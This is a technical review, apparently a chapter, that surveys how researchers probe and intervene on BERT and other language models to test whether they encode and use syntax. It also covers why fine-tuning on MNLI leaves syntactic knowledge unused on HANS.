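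A full parser scored 89.6% on SUD trees and 89.9% on UD, so the preference for UD isn't simply due to SUD being harder to learn. But it may come from the structural probe rather than BERT, if the probe is better at fitting flat trees. SUD trees are taller, with an average of 5.9 links from the top to the deepest word, compared with 4.2 for UD. Kulmizev and colleagues also found that the preference was stronger in languages where the two schemes differed more in shape.

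Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, found a similar dependence for semantic roles, the labels for who did what to whom. They used the same English and German sentences, labeled under several schemes. For English, the probes chose among 5 labels in one scheme and 189 in another. The choice of scheme changed the results in ways that made linguistic sense. A finding about which layer of BERT encodes semantic roles therefore depends partly on the scheme used to label them.

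A probe's results depend on its training target, even when the trees and vectors are the same. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the structural probe with a traditional parser that had an equally simple set of parameters, the perceptron probe of the nonsense experiment. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English, so the structural probe's UUAS isn't an upper limit on how much of the tree a simple probe can recover. The structural probe did better on a second metric. Each method did better on the metric that matched its training, because the parser learns to choose links and the structural probe learns to match distances.

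A more elaborate probe can do much worse. In *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) built the RH Probe, a neural network that writes out a sentence's whole constituency tree. Its input can include BERT's vectors, part-of-speech labels and Roark-Hollingshead (RH) distances. An RH distance measures how far up the tree two neighbouring words first belong to the same phrase. In "my dog is cute", the distance is 1/4 between "my" and "dog", which form a noun phrase, and 3/4 between "dog" and "is", which share a phrase only at the top of the tree. Niu and colleagues proved that if every phrase divides into two parts, these distances determine the whole tree except its labels.

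The probe got the structure of only 2.4% of sentences exactly right from BERT's vectors alone, and 7.7% from RH distances alone, even though those distances contain everything needed for a perfect score. The probe is evidently a poor parser, so its low score with BERT is not good evidence that BERT's vectors lack syntax.

Niu and colleagues conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information but not enough to reproduce syntax in full. Their results are mixed even on the first point. Adding BERT's vectors to the other two inputs raised the share of outputs that were well-formed trees from 16.5% to 18.1%, but lowered the share with exactly the right structure from 8.0% to 5.5%. They found better support by replacing one input with random noise after training. Well-formed outputs fell from 18.1% to 8.0% when they replaced BERT's vectors, but only to 14.8% when they replaced the RH distances.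 This shows that the trained probe relied on BERT, but not how much of the information it used from BERT was syntactic.

### Trees from BERT without a trained probe

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, avoided the problem of the probe's own learning by not training one. They measured how much each word affects BERT's vector for every other word. To find the effect of word j on word i, they mask word i and record the vector at its position. Then they mask word j as well and record the vector at position i again. The impact is the distance between the two:

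F(i, j) = ‖ H(x without i)ᵢ − H(x without i and j)ᵢ ‖

Here x is the sentence and H( )ᵢ is BERT's vector at position i. Suppose "are" is masked in "The keys are lost". Masking "keys" as well removes the information that the verb should be plural, so the vector at the verb's position should change a lot. Masking "lost" or "the" instead may change it less. Measuring this change for every pair of words gives a table of numbers called the impact matrix.

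To turn the matrix into a dependency tree, Wu and colleagues used a standard algorithm that finds the tree with the highest total impact among those whose links don't cross. They supplied the correct word at the top of each tree for both BERT and the baselines. The table shows the percentage of words assigned the correct parent in two sets of English sentences.

| Method | Short newspaper sentences | 1,000 sentences from the PUD treebank |
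|---|---|---|
| Impact matrix, BERT-base | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Next word is the parent | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Impact matrix, untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The large gap between trained and untrained BERT must come from pre-training, since the method has nothing else to learn from. But trained BERT beats a rule that always links each word to the next by only 7 to 9 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the links they recovered are simple and local.

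Some of the errors depend on the annotation. Ignoring the direction of links raised the lead on the PUD sentences to 12 points, with 52.1% of links correct. In "It closed on Sunday", the impact matrix puts "on" above "Sunday", as SUD would, while the UD annotation does the reverse. This is a single example, but it goes against the preference for UD that Kulmizev and colleagues found with a trained probe.

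The trees from perturbed masking are much less accurate than those from trained probes. This may be because trained probes supply much of the syntax themselves. It may also be because the impact matrix mixes grammar with everything else that links two words. For example, "lumber" may affect BERT's prediction of "saw" wherever the two words appear in the sentence. Perturbed masking has no trained parameters, so it can't learn to ignore such effects as a trained probe can.

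Wu and colleagues also extracted constituency trees by repeatedly splitting a sentence where the impact between the two parts was low and the impact within each part was high. They scored the trees with F1, which combines the share of correct phrases found with the share of predicted phrases that are correct. BERT's trees scored 58.0 on the short sentences and 42.1 on a standard set of longer ones. A right-branching baseline, which splits off the first word each time, scored 56.7 and 39.8.

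Niu and colleagues re-examined this result and found it inconclusive. On the short sentences, BERT's trees resembled the always-right-branching trees (78.6) more than the correct ones (58.0). The splitting method got 51.6 even with random vectors in place of BERT's, so it contributes some of the structure itself. With RH distances, it got only 67.0, so it can't reproduce the correct trees even from complete information.

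Niu and colleagues then tested the idea behind the method, that words in the same phrase affect each other strongly. If this is right, impact should be high between neighbours that meet low in the tree and low between neighbours that meet near the top, giving impact and RH distance a strong negative correlation. They found a weak positive one, averaging between 0.15 and 0.30. This is a serious problem for the constituency trees. It matters less for the dependency trees, where BERT's advantage over an untrained network was large, but it suggests that a method without trained parameters can still introduce its own assumptions about structure.

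### Predicting the vectors from the grammar

All these methods infer grammar from BERT's vectors. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) propose the reverse, an encoding probe that predicts BERT's vector for a word from a description of that word. The probe uses linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. For BERT-base, the description has a lexical part, which is the word's fastText vector, and a syntactic part, which includes the word's part of speech, its relation to its parent and its depth in the tree, all from an automatic parser.

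The error measure is the unexplained variance U, the share of the variation in BERT's vectors that the prediction misses. To measure the contribution of syntax, Shen and colleagues remove the syntactic features, fit the regression again and compare:

contribution of syntax = U(without syntax) − U(all features)

If, for example, all the features left 40% of the variance unexplained and removing syntax raised this to 43%, syntax would contribute 3 percentage points beyond what the words themselves explain. An ordinary probe can succeed by identifying the word, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. This method attributes to syntax only what the lexical features can't predict. It also measures contributions in the same units, whereas accuracies of 90% on one probing task and 70% on another are hard to compare.

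Predicting labels from a model's vectors can give very different results from predicting the vectors from labels. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but knowing the sounds barely helped predict those layers' vectors. Information about the sounds made up only a tiny part of what the vectors contained.

In BERT-base, removing either set of features increased the error, and removing the lexical features increased it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information beyond what the words alone explain. The nonsense experiment, which took away the words' meanings, led to a similar conclusion. The size of the two sets' contributions is less certain, because it depends on how many features each set has and how detailed they are.

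The syntactic set also includes each word's position and the number of words in the sentence, neither of which describes the parse tree. BERT receives position as part of its input, so some of the measured contribution could come from word order alone. The features include a word's relation to its parent but don't identify the parent. The experiment therefore tests whether BERT's vectors reflect a word's grammatical role and depth, but not whether they encode the links between words that the structural probe was built to find.

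## Whether BERT uses the syntax it encodes

BERT could encode a sentence's structure in its vectors without using that structure to predict words. One way to check is to compare models. If models rely on the trees that probes find, those with more accurate trees should make better grammatical choices. A more direct way is to alter the vectors and see whether the predictions change.

### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

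In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, most of which process text from left to right. The set includes two versions each of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but not BERT.

They trained three syntax probes on each model, including the structural probe. The orthogonal structural probe replaces the structural probe's matrix with a rotation and a separate scaling factor for each dimension. The head word probe identifies each word's parent, so it also has to predict the direction of each link.

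A model with generally better vectors might do well on both probing and grammar tests for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so these distances reflect word meaning rather than sentence structure.

For each model, they averaged the probe's score x over the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, measured the model's accuracy y on the minimal pairs, and fitted a line through the 32 points:

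y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

Here β₁ is the slope and ε is the error for each model.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A model whose structural-probe score was 10 points higher tended to score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value means that a slope at least this far from zero would turn up about 12% of the time if there were no relationship. Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in accuracy the probe score accounts for, here about 5%. It can fall below zero because it penalizes additional predictors.

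Results for separate areas of grammar were no better. Of 13 areas, only anaphor agreement (choices such as "himself" or "herself") correlated significantly with any syntax probe. The control probe, whose training involved no grammar, also had one significant correlation, with irregular word forms. A single correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on syntax.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared results within each model on four difficult sets of minimal pairs. In one pair, the model must choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" in "The prints of every vase ____ Nina", and the critical link joins "prints" to the verb. If the model relies on this link, it should tend to choose correctly when the structural probe finds the link and incorrectly when the probe misses it. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the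 time for most models, which is about what we would expect if the two were unrelated. For example, if a probe found the link in half the sentences and the model chose correctly in 70%, they would match 50% of the time by chance.

Whole trees were hardly more informative. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

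Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing doesn't reliably extract the knowledge behind a model's grammatical choices, and that tests such as BLiMP should be the standard for judging that knowledge. They say this finding "preempts" the question of whether models use the structure that probes find.

That last step goes too far. The models' overall BLiMP scores all lay between roughly 78% and 86%. If all 32 models relied on syntax to a similar extent, the remaining differences could come from vocabulary or training data, and probe scores would predict little. Chen and colleagues' work on attention provides an example. Syntactic attention did not correlate with BLiMP scores across 25 copies of BERT, yet suppressing it during training lowered the scores. The result across models is a good reason not to rank models by their probe scores, but it is weak evidence on whether a particular model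 uses syntax. Comparisons within models are more relevant to that question, though a model could still use a link that it encodes in a form the probe can't detect.

### Erasing a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT-base's vectors and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They first trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors. The classifier's weights define a direction θ in the vector space, and a projection removes whatever part of a vector h lies along it:

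h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

Suppose θ is (1, 1) and two words have the vectors (3, 1) and (0, 4). The projection subtracts 2θ from each, which leaves (1, −1) and (−2, 2). Both now give θ · h′ = 0, so the classifier can't distinguish them. But a new classifier might find the same property along another direction. The procedure therefore keeps training new classifiers and removing their directions until a new one does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes several directions.

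BERT's output layer then predicts words from what is left. Accuracy may fall just because the vectors contain less information overall, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. If that lowers accuracy as much, they don't count the original drop as evidence that BERT uses the property.

The table shows their results for masked words, using vectors from BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of these words correctly.

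| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to parent | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
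| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The clearest result is for the 12 basic parts of speech. Removing 240 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 points, while removing the part-of-speech directions lowered it by 24. The loss was largest for function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of".

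For phrase boundaries, by contrast, the probes were over 83% accurate, but removing the information made almost no difference. In a parallel experiment on visible words, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could predict a property and how much removing it hurt. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundary results show that BERT doesn't necessarily use a property just because a probe can predict it accurately.

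The results for a word's relation to its parent, such as "subject" or "object", are the most relevant to syntax trees but the least informative. One experiment removed 820 directions, which erased everything in BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors. Elazar and colleagues base their conclusion that BERT needs this information on the experiment with visible words, where removing it lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. But removing random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%. The 5-point difference is weak support for their conclusion because both removals left only 30 of the 768 dimensions.

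These results also apply only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers and then let BERT run through the remaining ones, the loss was greatest at layers 5 to 7, though still small for the starts of phrases. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but no longer use them by the last. This fits the structural probe results, in which trees are clearest in the middle layers.

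### Changing which clause a verb belongs to

Erasing a property can show that BERT needs it, but not whether BERT uses it as grammar requires. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The skater that the officers love ____ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, then changing the missing verb's vector to encode that the verb is inside the clause should make BERT more often choose a verb that agrees with "officers".

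To find out how BERT encodes the boundary, they trained classifiers to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. "Book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the training sentences were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so that the classifiers would not pick up number agreement. This gave eight perpendicular directions w, each of length 1. They then rebuilt the vector at the masked verb as

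h(inside) = h₀ + α Σ |w · h| w

Here h₀ is what remains of the vector after removing all eight directions, and α, which they set to 4, controls the strength of the change. The changed vector now indicates "inside the clause" along every direction. Replacing the plus with a minus gives the "outside" version.

In BERT-base, the wrong verb normally got 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are" in sentences with an attractor. The "inside" version raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. The "outside" version lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the share had little room to fall. In sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" version lowered it by up to 16 points.

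The changes had no significant effect when the two nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Ten sets of random directions did not produce the pattern, so general damage to the vector is an unlikely explanation. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to have a partly general representation of being inside a relative clause.

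This is the best evidence that BERT uses sentence structure, because the grammar predicted both which sentences would change and in which direction. But the effect is partial. Even at layer 7, BERT assigned about 78% of the probability to the correct verb, so either it has other ways of finding the subject or the eight directions capture only part of the boundary.

The experiment also found that BERT-base encodes the clause boundary in more layers than it appears to use. Classifiers could detect the boundary at every layer, but changing its encoding had the expected effect only in the middle layers, from about 5 to 8. In BERT-large, the effect appeared in layers 12 to 17 of 24. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in three smaller versions of BERT and none in the smallest, which has two layers.

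### Following number from the subject to the verb

Agreement also requires BERT to carry the subject's number to the position of the verb. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues traced this in BERT-base by applying Elazar and colleagues' method at one position and one layer at a time. They used Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. The table shows how many points of agreement accuracy BERT lost when they erased number from either the subject's vector or the masked verb's.

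| Layer | Erased at the subject | Erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions lowered the score by at most 1 point, except at the input vectors, where it fell by 3 to 6 points. BERT uses the information that the classifiers found. It depends on the grammatical number stored at the subject in the early layers, and on the number stored at the verb in the last few.

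Erasing number from either the subject or the masked verb at layer 8 barely lowers accuracy. By then, either both positions have a copy of it or other words do. To find out how the information reaches the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the subject. Blocking only the masked verb's attention lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, even over several layers. Blocking every word's attention lowered it by up to 40 points, with the largest drop when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words. Blocking attention in any single layer had almost no effect, which may help explain why disabling one attention head often makes so little difference.

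BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions from the masked verb, or the verb directions from the subject, did little harm to agreement. A single classifier trained on both nouns and verbs could predict their number almost perfectly, but erasing its directions at the verb also had little effect on agreement. An accurate probe can therefore find an encoding that the model doesn't use.

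This evidence is strong for number but more limited for syntax, because number belongs to individual words and BERT could pass it from a noun to a verb without representing the rest of the tree. Lasri and colleagues say they are not making claims about BERT's syntactic ability. The relative-clause experiment bears more directly on how BERT selects the right noun.

### Giving BERT a different parse

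Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, intervened on whole syntax trees. They used sentences with a missing word that determines which of two structures the sentence has, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling". The word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

They trained structural probes on BERT-large, then used them in reverse. Normally, training adjusts a probe to fit the vectors. Here they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the vectors z until the probe predicted the tree they wanted:

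z ← z − η ∇L(p(z), s)

In this formula, p(z) is the probe's prediction, s is the desired tree, L measures the difference between them, and η sets the size of each step. The gradient ∇L gives the change in z that increases the difference fastest, so subtracting it brings the prediction closer to the desired tree. BERT's remaining layers then processed the altered vectors as usual.

With a three-layer version of the distance probe, the tree in which the woman saw both made plural verbs more likely. The increases were significant at layers 6 to 14, among others. The method also worked on sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran". The tree in which the dog scratched the vet made pronouns such as "she" more likely, and the tree in which the vet ran made adverbs such as "immediately" more likely.

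Changing the vectors with a depth probe, which predicts how far each word is from the top of the syntax tree, had no consistent effect. None of the probes had a consistent effect in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. One test asked who was desperate in the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge". The answer depended less on the choice of tree than on the choice of layer. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the fine-tuned model might not use the syntax that the probes detected.

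The positive results show that BERT's predictions respond to more than whether a single word is singular or plural. But the experimenter has little control over what else the method changes. A probe with three layers can respond to many features of a vector, and the procedure can alter any of them to get the desired tree. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise describe such methods as powerful but less controllable than their own linear one.

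### Redundant copies and excessive damage

A negative result is harder to interpret, because BERT may encode the same information more than once. If a probe reads one copy and BERT uses another, altering the probe's copy won't change the prediction.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such copies by splitting the 768 numbers in BERT-base's layer-4 vectors into two halves. They estimated, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), how much each half revealed about a word's depth in the tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats, the second 2.6 and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves contained separate information, the whole would contain 4.8. Nearly all the information about depth in the first half is therefore also in the second. Some of this overlap may come from the words themselves, since articles, for example, are rarely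 at the top of a tree.

They hid a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, a technique called dropout. Because any one copy of the information might be missing, the probe learns to use all of them, and changing the vector to change the probe's output then alters every copy. Without dropout, changes made using the depth probe had little or no effect on pre-trained BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, as in the 2021 study. With 40% of the vector's numbers hidden during the probe's training, the effect was much larger.

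Tucker and colleagues also found signs that some fine-tuned models use syntax, where the earlier method had found none. They improved a question-answering model by adding syntactic information to its vectors. The negative result for question answering in 2021 is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning stops BERT from using syntax.

Elazar and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to redundancy, because it keeps removing information until no linear classifier can find the property. But BERT's nonlinear layers can recover information that a linear classifier misses. When they removed part of speech from visible words in one of the first seven layers, classifiers on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

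Removal can also take out other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the output layer each word's correct label and retrained it. If the label was all that BERT had lost, its word predictions should recover. Predictions did recover for the 12 basic parts of speech. For relations to the parent, accuracy on masked words rose only from 5% to 20%, compared with 57% originally, so the removal had also destroyed much other information.

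An intervention on a property is weak evidence that BERT ignores it if nothing changes, or that BERT uses it if the intervention ruins BERT's predictions. In the most convincing experiments, such as the one on relative clauses, researchers predict a particular error and then produce it without changing BERT's predictions for similar sentences.

### Causal studies from 2026

More recent experiments trace syntactic mechanisms in finer detail, mostly in models that read from left to right. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied agreement in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They ran a model on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", copied the activity of selected components from one run to the other, and measured how far the choice of verb moved:

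sufficiency = (G(original) − G(altered)) / (G(original) − G(other sentence))

G is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "is" to that of "are". If G were 3 for "key" and −3 for "keys", and copying some components lowered it from 3 to 0, those components would have a sufficiency of 50%. Yao and colleagues also measured necessity, how much of the model's preference disappears when they replace a component's activity with its average.

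In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model, a single attention head and 18 neurons (individual units in the small networks between attention layers) accounted for most of the agreement behaviour. The same components also worked in sentences with relative clauses and in natural text. The model had learned agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, using two attention heads. It later switched to a different head while its accuracy stayed high, so agreement scores alone can miss a change in how a model produces agreement.

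*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* found that the same few attention heads in Pythia 1B connected words such as "who" to their later position in seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the man that the boss scared". It found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever" across eight contexts that permit them, and suggests that these words also depend on meaning, which differs between contexts.

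Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more languages and larger models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They looked for directions that control agreement and similar phenomena in one language, then altered those directions in another. Across 15 languages and four models, the changes often had the same effect, especially when the two languages had similar grammar.

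In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated the vectors of seven large language models with a formula that combines each word with its structural role. They could then move a word from one role to another. For example, when they changed "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

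The language models in these four studies all read from left to right and have 410 million to 27 billion parameters, compared with 340 million for BERT-large. The studies make it more plausible that BERT uses syntax, because they show that training on word prediction can lead a network to do so, but they can't identify how BERT does it. A left-to-right model has to bring the subject's number to the last word before the verb, while BERT collects it at the masked verb itself and can also use the words that follow. In Pythia 1B, one attention head carries most of this information, whereas in BERT-base much of it reaches the verb through other words. Even within Pythia, the heads responsible changed during training, so there is little reason to expect the same arrangement in BERT.

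## Why fine-tuning can leave syntactic knowledge unused

Pre-trained BERT uses at least some of its knowledge of syntax to predict words, yet copies fine-tuned on MNLI usually label "The doctors visited the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer visited the doctors." Both findings can be true if, as McCoy and colleagues suspected, MNLI provides little training signal for applying the syntax BERT learned in pre-training.

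Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested this idea against a rival. Their Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT extracts the relevant syntax but doesn't use it for inference, because few MNLI examples show that it matters. Their Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that pre-trained BERT's vectors lack some of the syntax that HANS requires. The first hypothesis could be true of some constructions and the second of others.

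The hypotheses predict different results when researchers add to the fine-tuning data a few examples that break the lexical overlap rule. If BERT already has the syntax, a few examples of one construction should be enough for it to learn to use that knowledge, and the improvement should extend to other constructions. If BERT lacks the syntax, it has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference. It would then need many more examples, and examples of one construction would help little with the others.

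### Adding a few hundred examples

Min and colleagues made their examples by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences in which both were full noun phrases. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". In the most successful version, the original sentence was the premise, the swapped one was the hypothesis, and the label was "neutral". Some of these labels were wrong. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, the seller probably met the buyer too.

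They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI, each less than half a percent of the training data, and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times on each mixture. The table shows average accuracy on HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail. The "MNLI only" column comes from the 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random factors.

| Non-entailment pairs (% correct) | MNLI only | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
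|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Noun inside a prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Subsequence, all types | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Constituent, all types | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. With 405 added examples, BERT rejected all the swapped pairs in HANS, even though the added sentences used different vocabulary. It also improved greatly on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and", as the Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts.

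Accuracy stayed far below 50% on passives and most of the subsequence and constituent pairs. One exception was the false inference from "The managers heard the secretary resigned" to "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of passives may itself be inadequate.

Other kinds of added examples helped less. Pairs made by turning sentences into passives left accuracy on HANS's false passives at 1%, compared with 13% for the swapped pairs. Shuffled sentences with random labels did not help. Keeping MNLI's original premise and swapping only the hypothesis raised accuracy on false overlap pairs to 44%, compared with 73% for the best version, probably because the original premise often lacks some of the hypothesis's words, so these pairs contradict the overlap rule less directly.

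### A simpler explanation for the gains

The added examples also made BERT reject more valid conclusions. Its accuracy on entailed overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%, and its overall HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%. On passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy fell from 100% to 67%. Average accuracy across true and false passives fell from about 50% to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

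A model would produce much of this pattern if it simply rejected any hypothesis whose words are in a different order from the premise's. For example, "presidents" comes after "saw" in the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", but before it in the false hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". The order also changes in Min and colleagues' examples of prepositional phrases and relative clauses. But it stays the same in the false passives and in all the subsequence and constituent pairs, where BERT improved least.

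This rule can't explain everything, because BERT accepted two-thirds of the valid passives, which change the order, and learned to reject half of the pairs like the one about the secretary, which keep it. But the rule does make the spread to new constructions weaker evidence that BERT was drawing on abstract syntax. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) adds to this doubt. In its simulations, counterexamples helped models with similar-looking cases, but the models still failed on cases that contained only the more reliable feature.

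Other ways of improving HANS scores leave similar gaps. The best method that Ravuru and Srivastava tried on BERT-base raised accuracy to 55% on false overlap pairs, but only to 19% on subsequence pairs and 35% on constituent pairs. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019), BERT-large rejected 99% of swapped pairs without added examples, but only 30% of false passives and fewer than 1% of pairs like the one about the secretary. BERT-base scored 73%, 4% and 2%. The study calls BERT's problem a "teaching failure" of fine-tuning. But the larger model did much better on swaps and passives, so the training data can't be the only cause.

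### Whether fine-tuning erases the syntax

Another possibility is that BERT has the syntactic knowledge after pre-training but loses it during fine-tuning on MNLI. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) tested this by running edge probes and the structural probe on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI lowered probe scores by 0.2 points for parts of speech, 0.5 for the relation between linked words and 2.2 for phrase types. An untrained network scored 13 to 18 points lower than the original BERT on the same probes. Structural probe scores fell only slightly after fine-tuning, mostly at the last layer. When Merchant and colleagues trained only the last two layers, MNLI accuracy hardly suffered, so a network can learn the dataset with most of its layers unchanged.

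Other studies found more change. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) reports that BERT encoded linguistic features less precisely after fine-tuning, and *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found that the effect depends on the model and the task. Fine-tuning may therefore remove some syntactic information, but the losses Merchant and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on MNLI are too small to explain why BERT fails on most examples with swapped subjects and objects.

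Fine-tuning can still make a network's answers worse. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned inference into a fill-in-the-blank exercise for RoBERTa-large by putting a masked word between the premise and the hypothesis and comparing the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no". The network can do this exercise without fine-tuning, so they could measure how its answers changed as they trained it on more examples.

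| Training | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| 512 examples per label, with a penalty on changes | 82.7 | 60.2 |

As the training set grew, accuracy on HANS's false overlap pairs fell below 10%, while accuracy on the valid ones reached 100%. The penalty in the last row keeps the weights near their pre-trained values:

L = α L(task) + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

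Here θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning, θᵢ* is its pre-trained value, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α balances the two parts.

Utama and colleagues describe the decline on HANS as forgetting, but the untrained score of 62.6% is only about 13 points above chance, so the network had little ability to lose. The penalty may help by making the shortcut harder to learn rather than by protecting syntax. Bhargava and colleagues got lower HANS scores when they left the pre-trained weights unchanged.

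### How the shortcut develops during fine-tuning

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, looked for the shortcut inside the network. They fine-tuned BERT-large on 25 to 16,000 MNLI pairs labeled as entailment or contradiction. They turned each test pair into a question about whether the conclusion follows, made one copy with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded BERT's vectors for both.

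Two probes were used to predict the correct answers from these vectors. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on labelled examples. The unsupervised probe, Contrast-Consistent Search, has no labels to learn from. It searches for a linear transformation that gives the "yes" and "no" copies opposite values, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The table shows average accuracy at layer 23 of 24, where guessing scores 50%.

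| Fine-tuning examples | Supervised, MNLI (%) | Supervised, HANS (%) | Unsupervised, MNLI (%) | Unsupervised, HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 61 | just over 50 | just over 50 |
| 25 | 59 | 67 | 52 | 53 |
| 100 | 58 | 68 | 53 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 53 |
| 8,000 | 73 | 58 | 70 | 51 |
| 16,000 | 86 | 72 | 65 | 51 |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS | 83 | 83 | 84 | 65 |

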